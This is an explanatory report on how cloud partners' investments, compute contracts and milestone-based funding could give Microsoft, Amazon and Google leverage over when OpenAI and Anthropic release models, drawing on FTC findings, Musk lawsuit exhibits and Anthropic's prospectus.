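# How Microsoft, Amazon and Google Can Influence When AI Labs Release Models

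## The labs, their partners and the decisions at stake

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Both rent much of their computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the hyperscalers, which run cloud computing at the largest scale. The three companies have also invested tens of billions of dollars in the two labs and sell the labs' models to their own cloud customers. In this report, a lab's partner is a hyperscaler that both invests in the lab and supplies it with computing power. Because a lab needs that computing power to train and sell models, a partner may gain some influence over when a new model is released. How much influence depends on what the contracts allow and how the partner behaves. Considerably more public information about both has become available since 2024.

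### Why the labs need partners

Training a model means setting the billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Serving a model, also called inference, means running the trained model each time someone sends it a request. Both need compute, which includes large numbers of specialised chips working in parallel and the data centres that house them, with fast networks, cooling and large amounts of electricity.

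*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the cost of training models. He said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the figure would move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One hyperscaler wrote that the amount of compute had become the main limit on the quality of results across a broad range of AI tasks.

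Anthropic has promised Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Spread evenly, that is $11 billion a year, or about a third of Anthropic's annual revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026, when it took in $16.3 billion. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

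Few companies can build on this scale. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI, and the company still told investors that it was short of AI capacity. Serving users can strain that capacity as much as training models does. In late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the service had hit its limit of 6 million daily users. It had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

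Besides machines and money, a partnership can give a lab discounts, technical support and customers. FTC staff found that some labs paid much less for compute than they would have under certain advertised discounts, and that labs could call on the partner's engineers when something broke. Labs also gain customers through cloud marketplaces such as Amazon Bedrock, which let businesses buy access to many companies' models from the cloud provider they already use. Marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

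The partner receives shares and in some cases a portion of the lab's revenue. The lab also agrees to spend a large part of the investment on the partner's cloud, so much of the money returns to the partner. FTC staff call this circular spending. One hyperscaler judged internally that it ran little risk, because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if the lab failed to pay. In July 2019, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make more money from Azure than from its capped return on the investment.

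Partners also want the labs' technology. All three hyperscalers develop their own models, and one described its partnerships as a bridge until its own model became competitive. Another document likened working with a lab to a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. A partner is therefore a lab's supplier, part-owner, reseller and competitor at once, and its interests in a release can conflict. It wants a new model early so that it can resell it, but might prefer a delay because the model competes with its own.

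### Five partnerships

Published totals for Amazon's investment in Anthropic range from $8 billion to $18 billion, mostly because they were counted at different dates. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Amazon invested $8 billion through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, counted a further $5 billion in early June 2026, for a total of $13 billion. Amazon's report for the quarter ending 30 June lists two purchases of $5 billion each, in successive funding rounds, and EconoTimes adds these to the notes to reach $18 billion. The second purchase was made under a facility that lets Amazon invest up to $20 billion, and left $15 billion available. Much larger figures, such as the $74 billion in an Amazon filing from April, are estimates of the holding's value, not the amount Amazon had paid.

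Google's total investment in Anthropic is harder to determine. Public reports put it at $2.55 billion by January 2025. In April 2026 Google pledged up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion due immediately and $30 billion due only if Anthropic met certain milestones. Google also agreed to buy $10 billion of stock in a private sale alongside Anthropic's public share offering in November. According to EconoTimes, such a purchase reduces the amount still available under a linked financing agreement, so adding up the announced sums may count some money twice.

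The figures for the stakes in Anthropic are projections for after its offering, taken from its filing of 17 November, which Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) summarises. The shares generally carry no vote. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share count and price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) would have produced at most about $74 billion, including the underwriters' option on extra shares. The final price or the number of shares must therefore have risen, so the final percentages may differ a little from the projections.

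| Partnership | Investing since | Money invested or pledged | Latest stake | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 2019 | More than $13 billion invested | 27% (early 2026) | GeekWire |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 2023 | $18 billion invested by 30 June 2026; up to $15 billion more available | 14.7% (projection, November 2026); 23.8% if Amazon converts all its notes | EconoTimes; Technopolis News |
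| Google and Anthropic | 2023 | $2.55 billion reported by January 2025; up to $40 billion more pledged in April 2026 | 13.7% (projection, November 2026) | FTC; Nolan; Technopolis News |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | 2025 | $5 billion committed | – | Nolan |
| Amazon and OpenAI | 2026 | – | – | – |

A dash marks a figure that none of the named sources gives.

### What a partner could influence

A release decision has five parts: whether a lab makes a model available, when, to whom, through which channel, and after what testing. A lab can decide these separately. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as what Altman called a "research preview" of existing technology. When it added a paid subscription on 1 February 2023, it changed the terms of access to a chatbot that was already public.

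The sales channel a lab chooses matters a great deal to its partner. A lab can sell a model through its own app or through its own programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. It can also offer the model in a cloud marketplace or license it for use in a partner's products. A customer who buys directly from the lab may never open an account with the partner, so the partner may care where the lab sells a model even if it has no wish to hurry the release. The launch date also affects testing, because if training runs late and the date doesn't move, the lab has less time for safety tests.

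The claim that a partner influences releases can mean three things, which are easy to confuse and need different kinds of evidence. The first is leverage, the power to harm a lab in a way it cannot easily avoid, whether or not the partner ever uses it. A contract can be enough to establish leverage. The second is a direct request, in which somebody at the partner asks the lab to launch a model, hold it back or sell it in a certain way. The third is an effect on a release, which means that the lab would have decided differently without the partner.

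Suppose a lab plans to release a model in June after eight weeks of safety tests, and a payment from its partner depends on the lab's revenue by the end of that month. The payment term gives the partner leverage even if nobody mentions it. The partner's chief executive could also make a direct request, such as writing in April to ask for a May launch. If the lab then launches in May after four weeks of tests, the request may have caused the change, but so may a rival's launch or a test programme that finished early. Showing that the request had an effect would require evidence of the lab's plan from before the request and some reason to discount the other causes. A lab that knows about the payment can also bring the date forward without being asked, so a lack of requests in the record is weak evidence that a partner had no influence.

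A partner has less leverage over a lab that has alternatives, as OpenAI did in its early years. In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on AWS, and it moved to Azure after Altman grew tired of Amazon's terms. The next year it asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers for a project to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives declined because they thought it would cost Microsoft far too much, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

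Moving has since become harder. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to port its services to Azure, and according to FTC staff, changes in its public code suggest the work was still going on 17 months later. Chips add to the difficulty because Amazon and Google rent out the AI chips they design only through their own clouds, and the software for Amazon's chips doesn't work with any other maker's. A lab that builds its systems around these chips would have to change both its cloud and its code to leave.

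The partner also depends on the lab, which can make it reluctant to use its leverage. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, warned colleagues that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" if Microsoft turned down a larger deal. One hyperscaler in the FTC study worried that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would miss the chance to learn how to build and run such systems.

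### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what the public knows about these relationships comes from three bodies of documents, and each has gaps in different places.

The FTC study is based on compulsory orders that the agency sent in January 2024 to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand written answers and records from companies without accusing them of anything. Each company had to describe its influence over its partner, including over when products were launched or discontinued and who would get access to them. It also had to hand over senior managers' documents about any restrictions on a partner's freedom to make such decisions. The study is valuable because the FTC, rather than the companies, chose the questions.

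The published report is much less precise than the material behind it. Staff grouped or anonymised the findings to protect trade secrets, so a typical finding concerns "at least one partnership" without naming it. In one passage, staff report that a partnership gave the hyperscaler a right to provide input, but the subject of that input is redacted. The same passage mentions advance notice of important decisions, also without naming the partnership. Staff add that companies had used such rights to varying degrees, so a contract term alone does not prove influence. The companies' documents run only to September 2024, before Microsoft invested in Anthropic or Amazon in OpenAI, and staff did not offer the report as a legal or economic analysis.

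The exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit are far more specific about which executives wrote what, and when. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and Altman of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought about $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to the German broadcaster DW. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, including emails, text messages, slide decks and transcripts of depositions, which are interviews under oath before a trial.

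GeekWire calls the exhibits it examined a partial record, which Musk's side picked to support his claims, and redactions hide some prices and names. The documents mostly concern Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's and Google's internal dealings with Anthropic appear mostly in the FTC's anonymised findings, so the scarcity of quoted requests from Amazon or Google is weak evidence of how they behave.

The trial also did not settle whether the exhibits support the account of Microsoft's influence that Musk's lawyers gave. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them after the three-year deadline. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the jurors did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its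 verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors never reached the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

The newest evidence on Anthropic is the prospectus for its public share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October 2026 and had amended three times by 17 November. Its figures carry more weight than press estimates because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. In June, Nolan could only estimate that Amazon's stake was in the mid-to-high teens, in percentage terms. The November filing projects a stake of 14.7% and separately states what Amazon would own if it converted the rest of its notes.

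A company also attaches important contracts to such a filing as exhibits. US securities rules let it redact terms that it treats as confidential and that would not matter to investors, and Anthropic redacted its exhibits before publishing them. A term that governs when a model is released could therefore be redacted even if it matters a great deal to the public. The prospectus, written for people deciding whether to buy shares, describes obligations and risks but not the emails and meetings in which a partner would ask for a launch date.

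## How compute contracts make delay expensive

Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion by 2036, even if it doesn't use all the computing power. A lab has to sign such contracts years before it knows which models will need the capacity. A bill can therefore come due while the model whose revenue was supposed to help cover it is still in testing.

### From a signed contract to a late launch

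In April 2026 Anthropic committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over the course of a contract for computing capacity, even if it doesn't use that capacity. Amazon builds or leases data centres, fills them with chips and hands over the capacity in blocks. Anthropic starts paying as the capacity arrives, and owes the same amount whether or not it has a new model to sell. If a model planned for June slips to September, Anthropic has to pay for the summer's capacity from its older models' earnings or its reserves.

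*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes the three cloud contracts as they stood in the amended prospectus of 2 November. The Google and Amazon contracts contain a true-up, so Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. This applies even if Anthropic needs less capacity than it expected (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Two other large suppliers have different terms. SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, rents capacity to Anthropic under a contract that either side can later cancel. The chip maker Broadcom leases Anthropic tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google and Broadcom develop together. A Reuters report, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* (KSL), gives the size of that lease.

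| Supplier to Anthropic | Amount | Period | Anthropic's ways out | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach that Google fails to remedy | Sean; Zinner |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy | Sean; Zinner |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Breach by Microsoft, or capacity it has not delivered | Sean; Zinner |
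| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after first periods ending in January and March 2027 | Zinner |
| Broadcom (chip lease) | $125.2 billion | Five years | – | KSL |

Anthropic's income is much less certain than these bills. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Amodei said in December 2025 that too little capacity sends customers to competitors, while too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. If its forecasts are sound, that should leave it some room to release a model late.

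Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and its stock market offering has since raised more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the company's purchase and lease obligations for the following twelve months at $70.7 billion. The September reserves would cover those obligations almost twice, so a delay of a month or two would not threaten the company's survival.

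Anthropic's 计算 bill is growing quickly, which adds pressure to release models. Compute and infrastructure cost it $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $39 billion a year at that pace. Its obligations for the next twelve months, most of them for compute, are about 1.8 times that annual figure. Anthropic needs much more revenue to keep up, and a better model is one of the main ways to get it.

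### Why the published totals differ

The first filing, on 26 October, gave a lower minimum for Google, about $114.5 billion, which made the total for the three clouds $269.4 billion. The $6.8 billion increase a week later came entirely from Google, probably because the two companies had amended their contract as late as October. In May, Idaho Business Review's *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) had reported a much higher figure for Google, but Zinner could not establish whether it covered the same agreements.

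Totals for all suppliers vary more because the first filing left its table of overall obligations blank, so readers had to add up the contracts. Forlini (2026) arrived at the figure in her title, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. In Kahn's count, the three cloud minimums plus the maximum for SpaceXAI come to $389.9 billion, and smaller cloud companies and the chip leases account for the rest.

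The amended filings filled in the table, giving totals of $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. About half of the later figure falls due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. That figure excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

For a lab considering a delay, the compute spending it cannot cancel matters more than the total it has signed for. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) classed $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable.

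OpenAI's commitments are of similar size, but the public knows far less about their terms. AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion in signed contracts on 14 November. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle, a software company that also rents out data centres, and $250 billion is with Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion in contracts from OpenAI and Anthropic together, and subtracting Anthropic's minimum leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and most of its cancellation terms are unknown, so outsiders cannot work out what it would owe in a year of weak sales.

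OpenAI has also given investors larger figures, which describe planned spending rather than contracts. Its compute spending target rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

### How suppliers help pay their own bills

When the FTC studied circular spending, a partner's investment in a lab was about as large as the lab's promised spending on that partner's cloud. According to public reports that FTC staff collected, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic came with a spending commitment of at least $4 billion. While such money lasted, a late model made little difference to the lab's ability to pay its cloud bills, because the partner had in effect funded them.

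Amazon's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI now cover only part of what the labs have committed to spend with it. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, while Anthropic committed more than $100 billion. Even if Amazon pays the full $25 billion, some of which depends on targets, it will cover less than a quarter of the $110 billion minimum. Amazon has also invested $50 billion in OpenAI and paid the last $35 billion early, according to Darth Sahara's *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (2026). The $50 billion is a little over a third of what OpenAI appears to have promised Amazon. Customers or other investors have to provide the rest.

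Documents the FTC obtained suggest that several companies saw their investments in AI labs and the labs' cloud contracts as linked, though one hyperscaler said publicly that separate teams had negotiated the two. One hyperscaler listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among the reasons for its partnership.

Discounts also give labs a reason to stay with their partners. A lab with an unusually good price would lose it by leaving, so the partner's goodwill matters more when the contract comes up for renewal. Google advertised discounts of about 56% over three years on some AI machines to any customer, but FTC staff did not examine what other customers had negotiated privately, so it is unknown how much better the labs' prices are.

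Under an agreement with Broadcom that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can pay part of its chip rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes and will never pay that money out in cash. The notes can only replace the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes under the lease, and they could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion.

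The notes carry interest of 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with these notes and left the debt unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. The rate is 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and the same debt would then grow to about $1.9 billion.

This arrangement makes a short delay easier to bear, because Anthropic can postpone some of the rent until a new model is earning money. It offers much less protection in a crisis. Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make a large part of the lease due immediately and limit its use of the notes.

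### What a delay really costs

The Amazon minimum of $110 billion over ten years averages $11 billion a year, or about $30 million a day. The minimums for all three clouds average about $34 billion a year, or $94 million a day. At these rates, eight extra weeks of safety testing would appear to cost $1.7 billion at Amazon alone and more than $5 billion across the three.

These figures overstate the cost of delay because Anthropic would have to pay the same bills if it launched on time. A lab that holds back one model can also use its chips to keep serving older models and start training the next. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while Zinner puts all compute and infrastructure at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion. Kahn's figure for research alone, $9.7 billion, is higher than Zinner's total, but either figure implies that most of the money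 went to research and training.

Sean notes that a cloud company earns the contract money only as it builds the capacity, connects it to power and hands it over. If the supplier delivers late, the lab pays later. A daily average of the contract's cost hides this timing, since a contract may cost little in its first year and far more in its fifth.

What the lab loses by waiting is the profit that the new model would have added:

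cost of delay = days of delay × (daily profit with the new model − daily profit without it) + later profit from customers who leave for good

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each day of delay would forgo about $18 million in revenue. In the first half of the year, serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. If Anthropic paid for compute only when it used it, it would save those 15 cents on each dollar of forgone revenue, and an eight-week delay would cost about $880 million. If it had already paid for the capacity and had no other use for it, it would save nothing, and the same delay would cost just over $1 billion.

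The 10% is only an illustration. A minimum commitment makes a delay more expensive because the lab must still pay serving costs it could otherwise have avoided, which in this example equal about 15% of the lost revenue. Most of the cost of a delay comes from missed sales and would exist under any kind of contract.

Losing customers for good could cost much more than eight weeks of sales, though there is little evidence on how quickly they leave. Anthropic's revenue grew by roughly 140% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. He also mentions that business use may fall in the summer, and very fast growth tends to slow as a company gets larger. If customers did leave, the loss would be harder to absorb because Anthropic's fixed bills would not fall with its sales.

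### Why a lab cannot simply change suppliers

To escape a partner's influence, a lab would have to move its work to another cloud provider. This would be expensive because the minimum commitment would leave the lab paying both providers at once. FTC staff also found contract terms that could stop a lab from adding a second provider. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019, and the companies renewed that arrangement in 2023.

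Moving to another cloud or chip can become technically harder over time, because labs help hyperscalers design chips that suit the labs' own models. A chip that fits a lab's models well saves money, but it makes every other supplier's chips look worse. At least one hyperscaler wanted a partnership partly to keep a major lab from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

Replacing capacity at short notice costs far more than renting it on a long contract. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared several suppliers' contract prices per megawatt of electrical power used by the machines. Suppliers earned about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. At those prices, a lab that lost 100 megawatts it was renting for $1 billion to $1.9 billion a year on a five-year contract might pay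 about $4 billion a year to replace them quickly.

### The hold-up problem

Economists use the term "hold-up problem" for the way such dependence turns into bargaining power. Before signing a contract, a buyer can choose among several suppliers. Once one side has invested in something worth much less outside the relationship, the other can threaten to withdraw unless it gets better terms. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation".

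In a 1978 article, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian measured the exposure as the gap between what a supplier's current customer pays and what the next-best customer would pay. In their example, a printer leases a press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, and the next-best customer would pay $3,500. The publisher can demand a price cut of almost $2,000 a day before the printer would do better to switch.

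A cloud partner could make demands about an AI lab's release dates as well as about price. For example, it might offer faster delivery of new chips if the lab launches a model in time for the partner's annual conference. Whether the lab has to agree depends on which side would lose more if the partnership ended.

Rental prices suggest that in late 2026 the lab would lose more than the supplier. The lab would have to replace cheap long-term capacity at two to four times the price, while the supplier could rent the same machines to someone else for more than the lab was paying. The hyperscaler in the FTC study likewise expected to resell or use any capacity its partner could not pay for. But the comparison is rough, because the contracts differ in what they include and the short-term ones may cover only small amounts of capacity.

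The supplier would also be in a weaker position if it had to find new customers for a lot of capacity at once. Idaho Business Review carried a report that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for more than half of the $2 trillion in unfilled orders at the major cloud providers, though Reuters could not verify it. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum is about 19% of the orders AWS reported at the end of September. If either lab failed because demand for AI had fallen, rental prices would probably fall too, and the expected resale might not cover the cost of the machines.

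Some suppliers have also built or borrowed for a single lab. In 2020 Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and ranked it among the five largest publicly known. Oracle raised $20 billion and then had to assure investors that it had all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). A new company will borrow $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chip technology and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom is exposed to Anthropic through this deal because it will support the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the most senior loans (Broadcom, 2026, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*).

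Investors seem to take the suppliers' dependence seriously. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annual revenue was running at nearly $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had circulated earlier. The difference came from how investors had counted sales through cloud partners. *Adding It Up* (2026), another Cape Fear Advisors article, reports that Oracle's shares still fell by 6% that day and Broadcom's by 5%, but adds that the timing alone does not prove the revenue news caused the falls.

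The contracts rule out the crudest threats. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing power to force a launch, it would presumably breach the agreement. Unless Amazon restored the service, Anthropic could end the contract, and Amazon would lose the remaining minimum payments. A partner has more room where the contract leaves a choice open, such as the price of extra capacity or who gets the first chips of a new generation. Anthropic acknowledges a similar risk in its prospectus, warning that Broadcom's double role as supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest that might affect Anthropic's access to compute. Prospectuses list many risks that never materialise, so the warning is evidence that Broadcom has leverage but doesn't show that Broadcom has used it.

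Klein, Crawford and Alchian expected companies to avoid hold-up by owning the assets they depend on. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction with plans for its own data centres, which Forlini describes, but it would still need to get the chips from another company.

### Buying from several suppliers

A lab can also reduce each partner's influence by buying compute from several. Anthropic buys capacity from all three hyperscalers, SpaceXAI and smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda. It has also committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which does not appear in its prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* article of November 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three hyperscalers make up about 31% of its total commitments. OpenAI, which once depended on Microsoft alone, has now committed more money to Oracle than to Microsoft.

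A lab with several suppliers can move some of its work if one becomes difficult. It can gain bargaining power without leaving that supplier completely by threatening to place its next order elsewhere. This threat is more believable if the lab's code already runs on several kinds of chip.

A long list of suppliers can make a lab look more independent than it is. Google provides Anthropic with cloud capacity and also helps design the TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. SpaceXAI, another supplier, is a competitor, and either company can end their contract on 90 days' notice. The SpaceXAI capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running, so Anthropic could not easily replace it within 90 days. Each additional minimum commitment also raises a lab's fixed costs, so adding suppliers can make the lab less vulnerable to any one partner while making its need for new revenue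 more urgent.

### When there is too little compute

A shortage of compute, by contrast, can delay a launch. A new model needs enough chips to answer requests from its first day, and the lab may already be using those chips to serve its current model or train the next one. The lab can move chips from research, limit how much each customer uses, or offer the model to fewer people. If these steps aren't enough, it has to postpone the launch.

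AI chips have been scarce for years. In late 2023 developers reported waiting months to rent them from the major clouds, and one said that access was "literally not possible" without an existing contract or payment in advance. In October 2024 Amazon told investors that almost everyone had less AI capacity than demand. One hyperscaler in the FTC study complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its chips, which led to hoarding.

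Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) said in May that Anthropic had been relatively cautious about buying compute, and suggested that a shortage might have changed that. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how the company scrambled for suppliers after unexpected demand for its Claude Code and Cowork products. A lab in that position may sign a long contract on poor terms because it would otherwise have to turn customers away.

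During a shortage, a partner can affect a lab's release date without mentioning it, because the partner decides which customer gets the next block of capacity and also needs chips for its own models. Deliveries can also be late by accident. In late October 2026, Microsoft told investors that some of the capacity it rents from other companies would arrive later than planned. If any of that capacity was meant for Anthropic, the lab could cancel the undelivered part under its contract and avoid paying for it, but it would still have to find chips to run its next model.

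## Investment paid in stages when targets are met

Labs pay for computing capacity partly with investors' money, some of which they receive only if they meet targets. In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic up to $30 billion on such terms, and Amazon promised up to $20 billion. Investors call each instalment a tranche and its condition a milestone. If a milestone depends on revenue, a lab that postpones a new model may lose the next tranche as well as the sales.

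### How a staged investment works

Suppose an investor promises a lab $10 billion. It pays $4 billion when they sign the contract and will pay the other $6 billion if the lab's revenue reaches $20 billion in 2027. The two sides negotiate this target, often starting from the lab's own forecast. At the end of the year, the lab reports its revenue and the investor checks the figure against the contract's definition of revenue. If revenue is only $19 billion, the investor doesn't have to pay the $6 billion, but it may pay anyway, give the lab more time, or ask for cheaper shares in exchange.

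A lab close to its revenue target could meet or miss it depending on how revenue is defined. When a customer buys access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic could count everything the customer pays or only the part that Amazon passes on. The same choice explains the gap between the two figures for OpenAI's revenue in October 2026.

A cloud partner can also affect whether the lab reaches the target, which most investors can do only slightly. Cloud marketplaces bring in almost half of Anthropic's revenue, so Amazon's and Google's sales teams have some influence over whether it meets a revenue target. If a target depends on how much computing capacity is in use, the partner that builds the data centres has even more influence.

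Some targets are never written into a contract. An investor can tell a company that it will consider investing again once sales reach a certain level. The investor remains free to refuse if the company meets the target, or to invest if the company misses it. The best-documented target in OpenAI's history seems to have been informal in this way.

### OpenAI's $100 million target

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was $1 billion with an option to invest a second billion. In February 2021, while the companies were negotiating another investment, Altman emailed Microsoft's team that he was happy to move significantly from the proposed terms. According to GeekWire, he wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can" and wanted Microsoft to be enthusiastic about investing again soon. The companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion the next month. In the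 email, Altman connected quick profits for Microsoft with its willingness to keep investing, but he didn't mention any model or launch date.

By 2022, OpenAI had a goal of $100 million in revenue. Mira Murati, then its vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes at the time that this was the goal people at the company cited most. She also wrote that Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Murati later testified that Altman had told her the goal was important for continued investment from Microsoft.

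Murati's testimony is good evidence of what Altman told his staff, especially because she took notes before any lawsuit. It is weaker evidence of what Microsoft demanded, because she was repeating Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said. A chief executive who wants his staff to sell more has a reason to make an investor's wishes sound like a strict condition.

OpenAI responded by hiring more salespeople and expanding its business with large companies. Neither step requires a new model, although a larger sales team creates demand for one. ChatGPT was free when it came out that November, so it added no revenue at first.

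Microsoft does not seem to have treated the target as a strict condition. The companies began negotiating the $10 billion investment in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft made it in January 2023, about a week before OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT. The Information later reported that OpenAI's 2022 revenue was $28 million. If the $100 million target was for that year, OpenAI missed it and received the money anyway, probably because ChatGPT's success had changed what Microsoft expected to earn. But nobody at OpenAI could have known in the spring of 2022 that this would happen, and a target can change how a lab behaves even if the investor would have overlooked a miss.

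### The milestones in Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's milestones are written into contracts, some of which it published with its prospectus. Amazon described its $20 billion as "tied to certain commercial milestones" but did not specify them.

The published contract suggests that "commercial" here means something narrower than sales. Rijo reports that Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity, and that Anthropic redacted the number. If so, the payments follow the growth of Anthropic's computing on Amazon's cloud, and a late model would affect them only indirectly, because a lab that delayed a launch could still take the capacity and use it for research. Amazon's own delays in building data centres might also hold up the payments if the contract counts capacity delivered rather than capacity ordered.

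Amazon bought $5 billion of stock under this arrangement by the end of June, in the same quarter as the announcement. Either Anthropic met the first condition very quickly, or Amazon could invest the $5 billion without the condition being met.

Google's terms are more closely connected to releases. Anthropic said in April that the $30 billion depended on performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo instead describes a contract that allows Google to tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, so Google may have some choice about whether to impose them. Anthropic redacted the targets.

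Anthropic has since received much of this money or its equivalent. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $20 billion was still available from Google just before the stock market offering, which implies that Anthropic had already used $10 billion of the original $30 billion. Google's $10 billion stock purchase alongside the offering counts towards the same promise, so $10 billion of conditional money is left.

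Similarly, the chip maker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips. AMD paid $2.5 billion at the offering, before the delivery and installation milestones were met. That payment will count toward the first $2.5 billion due as the milestones are met. Together, Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion that had been conditional, and Anthropic can keep it whatever happens to its revenue or chip deliveries.

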